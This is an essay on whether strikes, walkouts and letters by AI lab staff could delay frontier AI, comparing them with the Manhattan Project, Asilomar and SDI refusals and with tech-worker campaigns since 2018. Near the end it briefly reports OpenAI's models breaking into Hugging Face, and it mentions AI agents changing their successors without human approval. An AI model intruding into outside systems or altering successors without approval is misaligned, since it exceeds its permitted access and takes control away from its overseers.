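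The DeepMind staff who want a union before automation makes them replaceable are probably right to hurry. The ability to do AI research unaided is one of the things that would make AI dangerous, so researchers who plan to strike only when AI becomes truly dangerous may no longer be needed by then.

### Who walks out

The model gives every researcher equal weight, but a walkout could do more harm than good if a lab loses a much larger share of its safety researchers than of its capability researchers. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers, and 60 from each group resign. The lab loses 60 per cent of its safety researchers but under 7 per cent of its capability researchers, and the safety share of its research staff falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. Under the square-root formula, ignoring AI labour, capability research loses about three days of progress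 over the next three months.

If the same 120 people had all been capability researchers, their resignations would have caused a delay of about six days and raised the share of safety researchers on the staff to 11.4 per cent. Of the two cases, only this one would leave the lab more careful than before.

A walkout could realistically draw equally from safety and capability teams, since so many of the public objectors work on safety. Organisers who want to slow AI should therefore ask safety researchers to stay, even if they are keener to leave than capability researchers.

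### When the delay would be real

A walkout by a fifth of one lab's staff can't delay AI for long, but a walkout by a few people nobody can replace could delay it longer. Suppose only twelve people know how to fix the faults that interrupt a training run across tens of thousands of chips, and all twelve stop work for three weeks just before a run begins. The run can't start without them, so the model is up to three weeks late, twice the delay from a fifth of the staff staying away for three months. The square-root formula doesn't apply to this case because it assumes that other people can do part of the missing work.

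Managers can limit the damage by teaching more people the job, having the company's AI agents diagnose the faults, or using the idle chips for experiments that speed up the following model. A small group therefore has the most power the first time it refuses, before the company has prepared.

A strike across every frontier lab would leave no unaffected rival to finish first, but it would be hard to organise and would cause only a short delay. If a fifth of researchers at every lab stopped work for three months, the most powerful model would arrive about ten days late, or about five if AI supplied half of the labour.

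If every capability researcher at every lab stopped work today for three months, AI development would probably be delayed by close to three months, because hardly anyone would be left to direct the AI agents. If AI could supply half of the labour without human direction, output would fall only to √0.5, or about 71%, of its normal level, and the same walkout would delay development by 0.88 months, less than a third of the delay it could cause now.

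A walkout causes real delay if most researchers at most labs join it, or if irreplaceable people walk out when the work can't continue without them. At a single lab, the second kind of walkout needs far fewer people.

### What a short delay can still achieve

Advocates of refusal can reply that delay was never the main goal. Even if a strike doesn't delay the next model much, it costs the company money, attracts attention and may persuade governments to act.

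A strike could cost an AI company a lot of revenue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. If all of that growth depended on better models, a strike that set the company back by ten days would have cost it more than $600 million that quarter. This is an upper estimate, because some of the growth comes from customers who are new to the existing models. But a company might well agree to an outside review of its next training run to avoid even a tenth of that loss. Much of the lost revenue would go to rivals, so a strike could hurt the company badly without slowing AI development at all.

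Even a small effect on policy could outweigh the direct delay from losing a fifth of a lab's staff. If a strike raised by three percentage points the chance that governments impose a six-month slowdown on the whole industry, the expected delay would be 0.18 months. That is more than the 0.15 months from the missing work in the example where AI supplies half of the labour. The three-point figure is invented, and a strike that annoyed legislators could just as easily lower the chance of a slowdown.

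Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does. This is a good argument for speaking publicly, but workers can do that without striking. A strike also proves that they are willing to make sacrifices for what they say.

Managers could use the short delay against the strikers. If a fifth of the researchers walk out and the next model appears on schedule, the company can tell reporters that it never needed them. The strikers have a good answer, at least for the public: if a lab can lose a fifth of its researchers without falling behind schedule, that shows how much of its research no longer depends on people, which is what many of the strikers were trying to warn about.

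## Earlier refusals by scientists

Scientists have refused work before because they feared what it would lead to, with different results. One physicist left the atomic bomb project in 1944, and the project continued. Biologists around the world put off certain genetic experiments in 1974, and the US government then wrote rules for them. In the mid-1980s thousands of academics turned down money for missile defence, but the programme's budget kept growing for several years.

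### The atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that the Germans had given up, so he asked to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the security staff there had a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. He could easily disprove the accusation, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He said he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

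Holdren's *Retrospective* describes Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. His departure could hardly persuade colleagues who didn't know why he left. Some of them also thought the project should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Others wanted to see whether the bomb would work and meant to join the debate about its use only after the first test. The test took place on 16 July 1945, which left them three weeks before the Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) quotes the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who was later disappointed that quitting had not even crossed his mind.

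Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project, tried a petition instead. His first version asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures at the project's Chicago laboratory, according to *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, and Szilard then softened it to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), accepted that the bomb might be necessary if Japan knew the exact terms of surrender and still refused them. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard, only eleven more than had signed the first version.

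Secrecy kept the number of refusals on the Manhattan Project down. Many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb, and those who did could not freely discuss it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how military authorities stopped Szilard's petition from circulating at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

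The petition then went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. He held it until August, and an assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret. Truman never saw it. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war. Some could not get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted to do the work. Two lists in the government's files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many left the project.

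Szilard did not expect his petition to succeed, but he wrote in its cover letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*) that scientists should go on record against the bomb on moral grounds, however small their chance of influencing events. The signers did not stop work, and by mid-July a threat to do so would have achieved little because the first bombs were nearly ready. Rotblat left while the bombs still needed work, but he left alone. A joint refusal in late 1944 might have mattered more, although Groves could still have cited the war with Japan to justify continuing.

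### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain could escape and spread disease. After a conference in 1973, scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, who gathered a small group in April 1974.

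That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, into bacteria. For other animal DNA, they asked researchers only to think carefully before inserting it into bacteria. Berg stressed in an interview (DNA Learning Center, *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*) that the group had not thought every experiment dangerous and had not called for a general halt.

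Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* compared the pause with a 1939 appeal by a few physicists, who asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. Leo Szilard led that effort, which soon broke down because a group in Paris published anyway.

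The biologists had several advantages. Few laboratories could do the experiments yet, and the letter's eleven signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique. The signers were giving up the same experiments they asked others to give up. A biologist could tell from the ingredients whether an experiment was on the list, and could do plenty of other interesting work in the meantime. Anyone who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results, and publication was the main reward for doing the experiment. The pause also had an end in sight, because the letter called for an international meeting early the next year.

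About 140 scientists came to that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match the safeguards to the risk. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had already set up a committee to write rules, as Berg's letter had asked. The committee first met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment and a list of banned experiments. The seven-month voluntary pause had led to rules that universities could lose their grants for breaking.

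Competition put the rules under strain. In early 1977, a San Francisco team competing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work. Commercial interest had begun earlier. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The pause would have been much harder to keep if companies had already been earning billions from the technique in 1974.

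### Whom Asilomar protected

Critics of Asilomar think it protected scientists' freedom to govern themselves as much as it protected the public. Berg's later remark, quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" gives them some support. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that they had also narrowed the subject to laboratory safety, which they knew most about, and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans.

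The criticism is fair about who attended, since nobody at Asilomar represented the people who cleaned the laboratories or lived near them. But the scientists did not keep control for long. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and then passed its own safety law, and the federal government later added members of the public to the NIH committee. Congress considered bills to regulate the research in 1977, but biologists lobbied against them and none passed. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, was among the opponents. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, he came to regret supporting the pause.

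Watson had a point, since the feared epidemics never came and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. But the pause did little harm, and nobody could have known in 1974 that the danger was small. Scheffler (2025) finds in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules in the Boston area even helped the biotechnology industry operate there.

AI researchers who call for a pause can expect the same suspicion, especially if their employers endorse it. They could address some of it by inviting people outside the industry to help decide when the pause should end.

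### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press nicknamed Star Wars. Most of the money went to weapons laboratories and military contractors, but the programme also offered grants to universities.

In May 1985 David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, two young physicists at Cornell, began a campaign against taking Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) grants. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started one at the University of Illinois. The signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society. They thought the missile shield would not work and would speed up the arms race. They also thought respected universities would make the shield look more credible to Congress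 by taking the money, whatever their scientists did with it.

A year later, 3,700 academics and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In the 20 leading physics departments, 57 per cent of the faculty had signed. Engineers were less willing. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that up to a quarter of his colleagues were interested in SDI contracts, Physics Today reported in November 1985.

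The pledge did not leave the programme short of researchers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, a spokesman said the programme's university division had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in early 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. Even if half the applicants had withdrawn, there would still have been five for each grant. The programme's chief scientist added that most signers worked in fields it did not need. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Gronlund also conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

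It is harder to tell whether the pledge turned Congress against the programme. In May 1985, before the pledge had spread, a House panel voted to cut the $3.7 billion request for the following year by 32 per cent, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs $1.2-Billion Cut in 'Star War' Funds Request* reported. Congress cut the 1987 request by 27 per cent, to $3.5 billion. For 1989 it authorised $3.73 billion, 17 per cent less than the administration wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from one panel and the administration had lowered its request by 1989, but there is no sign in these figures that the pledge made Congress harsher.

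In *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, Scribner attributes weakening support for SDI in Congress to technical studies and to anger at the administration's new reading of a treaty on missile defence. The most damaging study, by the American Physical Society in 1987, found that scientists would need at least ten more years of research just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could work for missile defence. The pledge may also have weakened support by showing legislators that such doubts were common. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, admitted in 1986 that the campaign for signatures was having a lot of impact.

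Historians have focused more on how the pledge affected scientists. Bridger thinks it significant that so many spoke out after the bitter divisions of the Vietnam War, but she also describes many others who took the money despite doubting that the shield would work. Rebecca Slayton's *Discursive Choices* treats the boycott as a social movement that challenged military research at universities while letting its members still see themselves as scientists.

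Public opinion barely moved. In one poll, 62 per cent of Americans thought the shield could work in January 1985, and 58 per cent did in November. The programme received its largest budget yet, $4.15 billion, for 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). By the time the government announced the end of the Star Wars era in 1993, the Soviet Union had collapsed and the programme had cost more than $30 billion, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993). The pledge probably helped to discredit the idea of a perfect shield, but it did not stop the spending.

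Even some sceptics of the programme disliked the campaign. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to refuse its money. Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban the research from campus but dropped the idea. The pledge was easier to defend than a ban because it bound only the people who signed it.

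### Which conditions hold for AI

The biologists got what they asked for, and they had four advantages that the physicists mostly lacked. The table compares the three cases with frontier AI in 2026.

| Condition | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | SDI | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small field that can talk openly | No, because of secrecy | Yes | Open, but large | Partly |
| Clear list of what to refuse | No | Yes, two types of experiment | Yes, one source of money | Yes for contracts, not yet for capability research |
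| Funder willing to write rules | No | Yes, the NIH | No | No |
| No military rival | No | Apparently | No | No |

The research leaders of every frontier AI lab would fit in a room at Asilomar, but they could not speak as freely as the biologists did, because their methods are trade secrets. The wider group of AI staff is also much larger, since the July 2026 staff letter had about nine times as many signatures as Asilomar had scientists. A researcher who broke an AI pause could also profit without publishing anything, because her company could sell a better model.

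There is still no agreed list of AI work to put off. A biologist could tell beforehand that an experiment used DNA from a tumour virus, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Developers could instead list things that are easy to observe, such as training runs above a certain amount of computing power, or experiments in which AI agents change their successors without human approval. A limit on computing power would need frequent revision because better methods let a lab do more with the same chips.

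The biggest difference may be that AI research lacks a funder suited to enforcing safety rules. The NIH paid for much of the research it regulated, and most university biologists could not do without its funding. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, and they mostly want better models soon. The Pentagon is also a customer, but it spent early 2026 pressing Anthropic to accept fewer limits. Rules with penalties would therefore probably have to come from legislators, who usually take longer than the sixteen months between Asilomar and the NIH guidelines.

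AI development also involves military rivalry, which is why the argument that others will carry on if researchers refuse has so much force. Reagan used the same argument for SDI. *President Demands That Congress Keep ‘Star Wars’ Alive*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he called it irresponsible to discuss the programme's budget without considering what the Soviets were doing.

A treaty also helped the biologists. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. Western scientists could assume that no army was racing to use their discovery, and the pause held partly because they did not know that the Soviet Union was secretly building a huge biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. AI researchers already know that armies want their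 work, so they would need an agreement between governments more than the biologists did, along with some way to check that both sides were keeping it.

An AI researcher who refuses work also gives up more than most of the SDI signers did. A professor who turned down one grant kept her salary and could apply for others. Staff at government and industrial laboratories had little control over their funding, and for some of them signing the pledge would have meant promising to resign. Their organisers therefore wrote a separate letter, which only asked Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research, and about 2,100 people signed it. Employees of frontier AI labs are in much the same position as those staff.

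## What tech-worker campaigns have achieved since 2018

Thousands of technology company employees have campaigned since 2018 over what their employers build and who buys it, although they have at least as much to lose as the laboratory staff for whom the Star Wars pledge was too risky. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after its staff objected, but in April 2026 it signed a much broader one despite similar objections. Very few of the campaigns in between stopped any work, so they are better evidence about letters and protests than about strikes.

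### Where bargaining power comes from

Soon after the first successes, Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, asked why they had happened and whether they would continue. Belfield takes a definition of bargaining power from labour economics: one side is strong if it can make a failure to agree expensive for the other side, and can avoid or absorb its own costs. Five factors affect how strong employees are:

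- What the company sells. Online services need constant maintenance, so managers can't easily sit out a dispute. Google, which serves the public, also has more to fear from bad publicity than Palantir, a data company that sells to a few large clients.
- The structure of bargaining. Few tech workers have a union, and many have signed agreements that limit what they can say in public, even after they leave.
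- How the company makes its product. An AI developer relies on highly skilled people and can't carry on with a skeleton crew.
- The labour market. Employees are stronger when replacements are scarce.
- Commitment. A threat works better when staff are willing to act together and, if necessary, to leave.

In Belfield's view, all of these except the structure of bargaining favoured AI staff in 2020. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had made a similar point in 2019, advising researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. A small British survey found that 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of tech workers in general.

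Belfield was less sure about the future. Universities were training more people, and a larger workforce whose members had not all met at the same few conferences might be less united. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so it was unclear how scarce their skills were.

Belfield also compares employees to veto players, a political science term for anyone who must agree before a change can happen. In 2018 managers and the Pentagon seem to have assumed that they could decide on military AI between themselves, and then found that staff had to agree too. But a veto can only block a change, and once a company has signed a long contract, the staff are the ones asking for a change. Either managers or the customer can then refuse it.

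### Eight campaigns

The table compares the best-known campaigns. For those of 2026, the last column gives the position later that year.

| Campaign | Demand | Number taking part | Work withheld? | Employer's response | Result a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should stop analysing drone footage for the Pentagon | 3,000 to 4,600 signers, about 12 resignations | Hardly any | Let the contract lapse | Google was out and Palantir was in |
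| Google walkout, 2018 | Fairer handling of sexual harassment | About 20,000 | Yes, for one day | Ended forced arbitration for full-time staff | The change held, but Google had not met other demands |
| Project Nimbus, since 2021 | Google and Amazon should end a cloud contract with Israel | About 400 signers in 2021, dozens at sit-ins in 2024 | Briefly, at the sit-ins | Google fired about 50 people | The contract continued |
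| Microsoft and Israel, since 2024 | Microsoft should stop serving the Israeli military | More than 1,000 signers | Hardly any | Fired protesters | No change, but one unit lost some services four months later |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The board should reinstate Sam Altman and resign | More than 700 of about 770 | No, but staff threatened to leave | The board gave way within five days | Altman was still in charge |
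| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 at Google, over 100 at OpenAI | No | OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal, then reopened parts of it | Google had signed a looser deal |
| Google letter, April 2026 | Google should refuse classified military work | More than 600, later about 1,000 | No | Signed the deal | Google had not withdrawn |
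| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should help build the means to pace AI | 1,134 at first, later more than 1,300 | No | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | No promise of legislation by the end of September |

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used software to find people and objects in drone footage. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) reports that employees then sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". Counts of the signers range from about 3,000 to Firstpost's 4,600, probably because people kept signing. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract.

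There is good evidence that the employees caused this decision. According to Android Authority (2018), Greene told them that the backlash had been bad for the company. Hostile press coverage and a letter from outside academics added to the pressure, but much of the coverage was about the employees' revolt.

Google also gave up fairly little by dropping Maven. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the contract as part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government, so Google was giving up some future business too. But it did not have to break the contract, because it finished the work and let the contract expire in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that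 Google had not promised to avoid other military AI contracts.

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said the work might conflict with the new principles, but also that it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required. Staff pressure was therefore at most part of the reason for the withdrawal.

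The military work continued after Google left. Palantir soon took it on, and the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command of the US military now uses the system and that the Pentagon has decided to give it stable funding. Maven has reportedly supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Lawfare.

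The campaign may have made Maven harder for outsiders to examine. According to Lawfare, the programme became exempt from freedom of information requests not long after the controversy at Google. This may be a coincidence, but a government that expects protests has a reason to keep such work secret.

Google's staff kept the company out of weapons work for several years, under a promise that Google made in June 2018 and withdrew in February 2025. That matters much more to engineers who do not want to help choose targets than to people under drone surveillance.

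In June 2018, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused earlier that year to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's computers physically separate from other networks. Google needed the feature to win sensitive government contracts, and it postponed the work. It now sells an air-gapped cloud to governments, so the refusal delayed the feature but did not prevent it. Of all these campaigns, this refusal most closely resembles the stoppage that a small group of capability researchers might attempt.

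Researchers can also withhold cooperation from an institution they don't work for. In April 2018, 50 of them promised to boycott KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because one of its centres was working with an arms company. Belfield reports that KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. This was an easy concession to win, because the researchers gave up little by joining the boycott and KAIST may never have planned to build such weapons.

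Google employees objected to a second project that August, after The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two organisers warned in an email that fighting one bad project after another was an "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google told Congress in July 2019 that it had ended the project. Members of Congress and Vice President Mike Pence had also criticised Dragonfly, so staff opposition was only one of several causes.

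### The Google walkout

On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The New York Times had just reported that Google paid a senior executive, Andy Rubin, $90 million when he left after an accusation of misconduct, which he denied. The organisers' demands included an end to forced arbitration, a contract term that makes employees take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

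A week later Google let staff take harassment claims to court. In February 2019 it extended this right to all disputes with full-time employees. The organisers had also asked for an employee representative on the board, but Google did not appoint one.

The #MeToo movement was putting pressure on every large employer at the time, and Microsoft and Uber had already dropped forced arbitration for harassment claims. Google might well have done the same without a walkout, but it acted within days of the walkout and later extended the change beyond harassment claims, so the walkout probably made the change faster and broader. Belfield says only that the walkout contributed.

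This time the problem did not move to a competitor. A rival can take over a contract that Google drops, but it gains nothing when Google's employees win the right to sue. Facebook made a similar change the day after Google's first announcement, and in 2022 Congress let employees nationwide take sexual harassment claims to court.

AI researchers should be careful about taking encouragement from this case. The walkout was about how Google treated its own staff, and managers could meet the main demand without losing a product or a customer. One newspaper columnist argued that such a peaceful protest would strengthen the company's reputation.

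### Cloud services for Israel

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. About 400 employees of the two companies signed a letter against it that October, most of them anonymously. In April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired about 50 people, including some who said they had not taken part, and the contract continued.

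Israel's finance ministry said in 2021 that the Nimbus contract did not allow the companies to shut down services because of a boycott. According to *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025), such clauses have since become part of how companies handle activism. Staff who persuade their managers may still fail, because the managers would have to break a contract. Nimbus also had an initial term of seven years, so its opponents could not simply wait for it to expire, as the Maven contract had.

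Employees at Microsoft began a similar campaign in 2024 against the Israeli military's use of Azure, the company's cloud service. Over the next year more than 1,000 signed a petition, and a few interrupted executives in public. Joe Lopez, an engineer, interrupted the chief executive's keynote in May 2025. Microsoft fired him and several others. That month the company also said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

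Microsoft changed its position after a newspaper investigation. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence agency, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September it cut the unit off from some of its services. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged The Guardian's reporting when he announced the decision.

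Press coverage seems to have done more than the protests to win the concession. Microsoft made it within seven weeks of one investigation, after responding to more than a year of petitions and interruptions with a denial. But the reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on people inside the company, and the story might have embarrassed managers less without the earlier protests. Some shareholders were also asking the company to examine how customers used its products.

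Part of the harm probably moved to another provider. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 took its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the story and planned to use Amazon's instead. Microsoft also kept other contracts with the Israeli military.

### OpenAI in November 2023

No campaign since 2018 has won its demand faster than the one at OpenAI in November 2023, when over 90 per cent of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. The staff met almost every condition that Belfield lists. They were hard to replace and nearly unanimous, and Microsoft's offer to hire them all removed most of the personal risk. The company could not have carried on with the few dozen who had not signed.

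However, investors were also pressing the board to bring Altman back, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. The board had given no clear reason for dismissing him, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

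The threat to leave still seems to have mattered most, since the investors' money would have been worth little in a company without staff. But the board's job was to put the company's mission above its profits, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats. He rejoined the board in March 2024. By the end of that year, Sutskever and many of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers had left the company.

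The episode shows that a frontier lab will give way very quickly if nearly everyone threatens to leave. It is much weaker evidence that staff could win a slowdown this way, because investors would oppose them.

### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" put pressure on its competitors, which were also negotiating with the Pentagon. Staff at Google and OpenAI signed a public letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", to try to stop the Pentagon from playing the companies off against each other. They reasoned that this tactic would fail if employees at each company knew where the others stood. Signing the letter let them share their positions, but it did not commit anyone to stop work.

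OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Staff protested, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The employees' influence is impossible to separate from the customers', but the boycott fits Belfield's point that companies with a popular consumer product are sensitive to public anger.

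Google signed its own deal despite the April letter from more than 600 employees, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Legal experts told Nolan that the contract's language on surveillance and autonomous weapons does not bind the Pentagon, as Turner had complained. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract contained a firmer promise on some kinds of surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the contract.

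Google had about nine times as many signers as OpenAI had in February, but ended up with weaker terms. This may be partly because OpenAI went first and took most of the public anger. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google seemed to hope people had moved on. Many of the researcher's colleagues had not heard of the deal, because Google had never clearly announced it.

Neither letter stopped the use its signers feared. The letters may have encouraged Anthropic's managers to hold out, but the managers had already refused without them. The DeepMind union drive is partly a response to these failures, and its members are asking for more than a letter could win.

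### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* was a different kind of campaign because its signers appealed to the US government, not their employers. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Some press coverage overstated the request. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

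The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The companies' support is therefore hard to count as a concession to staff, because some of their leaders had helped make the request. In its statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic cited its own research from the previous month and noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed.

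Belfield's theory of epistemic communities suits this letter better than his theory of bargaining. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about their field and a policy goal, and governments listen to it because of what its members know. It is most persuasive when the subject is new and uncertain, when it can reach the people in charge, and when it is more united than its opponents. The July signers met these conditions fairly well. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, describes the signers' agreement across rival companies as striking. But experts who only advise a government can't penalize it for ignoring them.

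There is little evidence so far that the letter changed policy. In mid-September, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. On 29 September, Johnson appeared at the White House with President Trump and several AI executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In November, Amodei was still proposing principles for a law.

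Later decisions to slow down or regulate AI also have other likely causes. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face shortly before the letter appeared, which alarmed people inside and outside the labs. In the two months before the letter, the government had also forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and OpenAI to delay the full release of another, according to Nolan. Amodei borrowed the letter's title for his September essay but did not name the letter among his reasons for slowing down, so he may have taken only a slogan from it. Crediting the letter with a particular pause or bill would require a statement from the people responsible, or at least a sign that they had been undecided until they read it.

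### Which tactics activists trust

Abdalla searched American newspaper reports from the 1980s to March 2025 for actions by Google and Microsoft employees, including lawsuits, leaks and resignations by individuals. Of the 11,859 articles found, 154 described such actions. The study lists 153 actions, and only one was a strike. The most common tactics were anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions. The most common cause was pay and working conditions, with military work and AI ethics far behind.

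Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and have since declined, perhaps because employees protest less or because newspapers cover protests less. The search missed many actions, since only about 40 per cent of the actions overlapped with those in an existing database of tech-worker protests.

In the second part of the study, current and former employees who had taken part in such actions compared 37 tactics. They saw four at a time and chose the most and least risky, then the most and least impactful. A tactic's score is the share of times people ranked it highest minus the share of times they ranked it lowest, so scores run from −1 to 1. The table gives some of the results.

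| Tactic | Times reported | Risk to the worker | Impact overall | Immediate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition or other quiet internal protest | 33 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Anonymous leak | 33 | −0.36 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Public resignation in protest | 7 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Refusal to build something | None | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Strike | 1 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Forming a union | 10 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

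Petitions are among the most common tactics and among those activists trust least. Activists rated strikes far higher and considered them less risky than resigning in public protest. Of these tactics, they rated forming a union highest for overall impact but close to zero for immediate impact, which is a problem for AI researchers who expect to lose their leverage within a few years.

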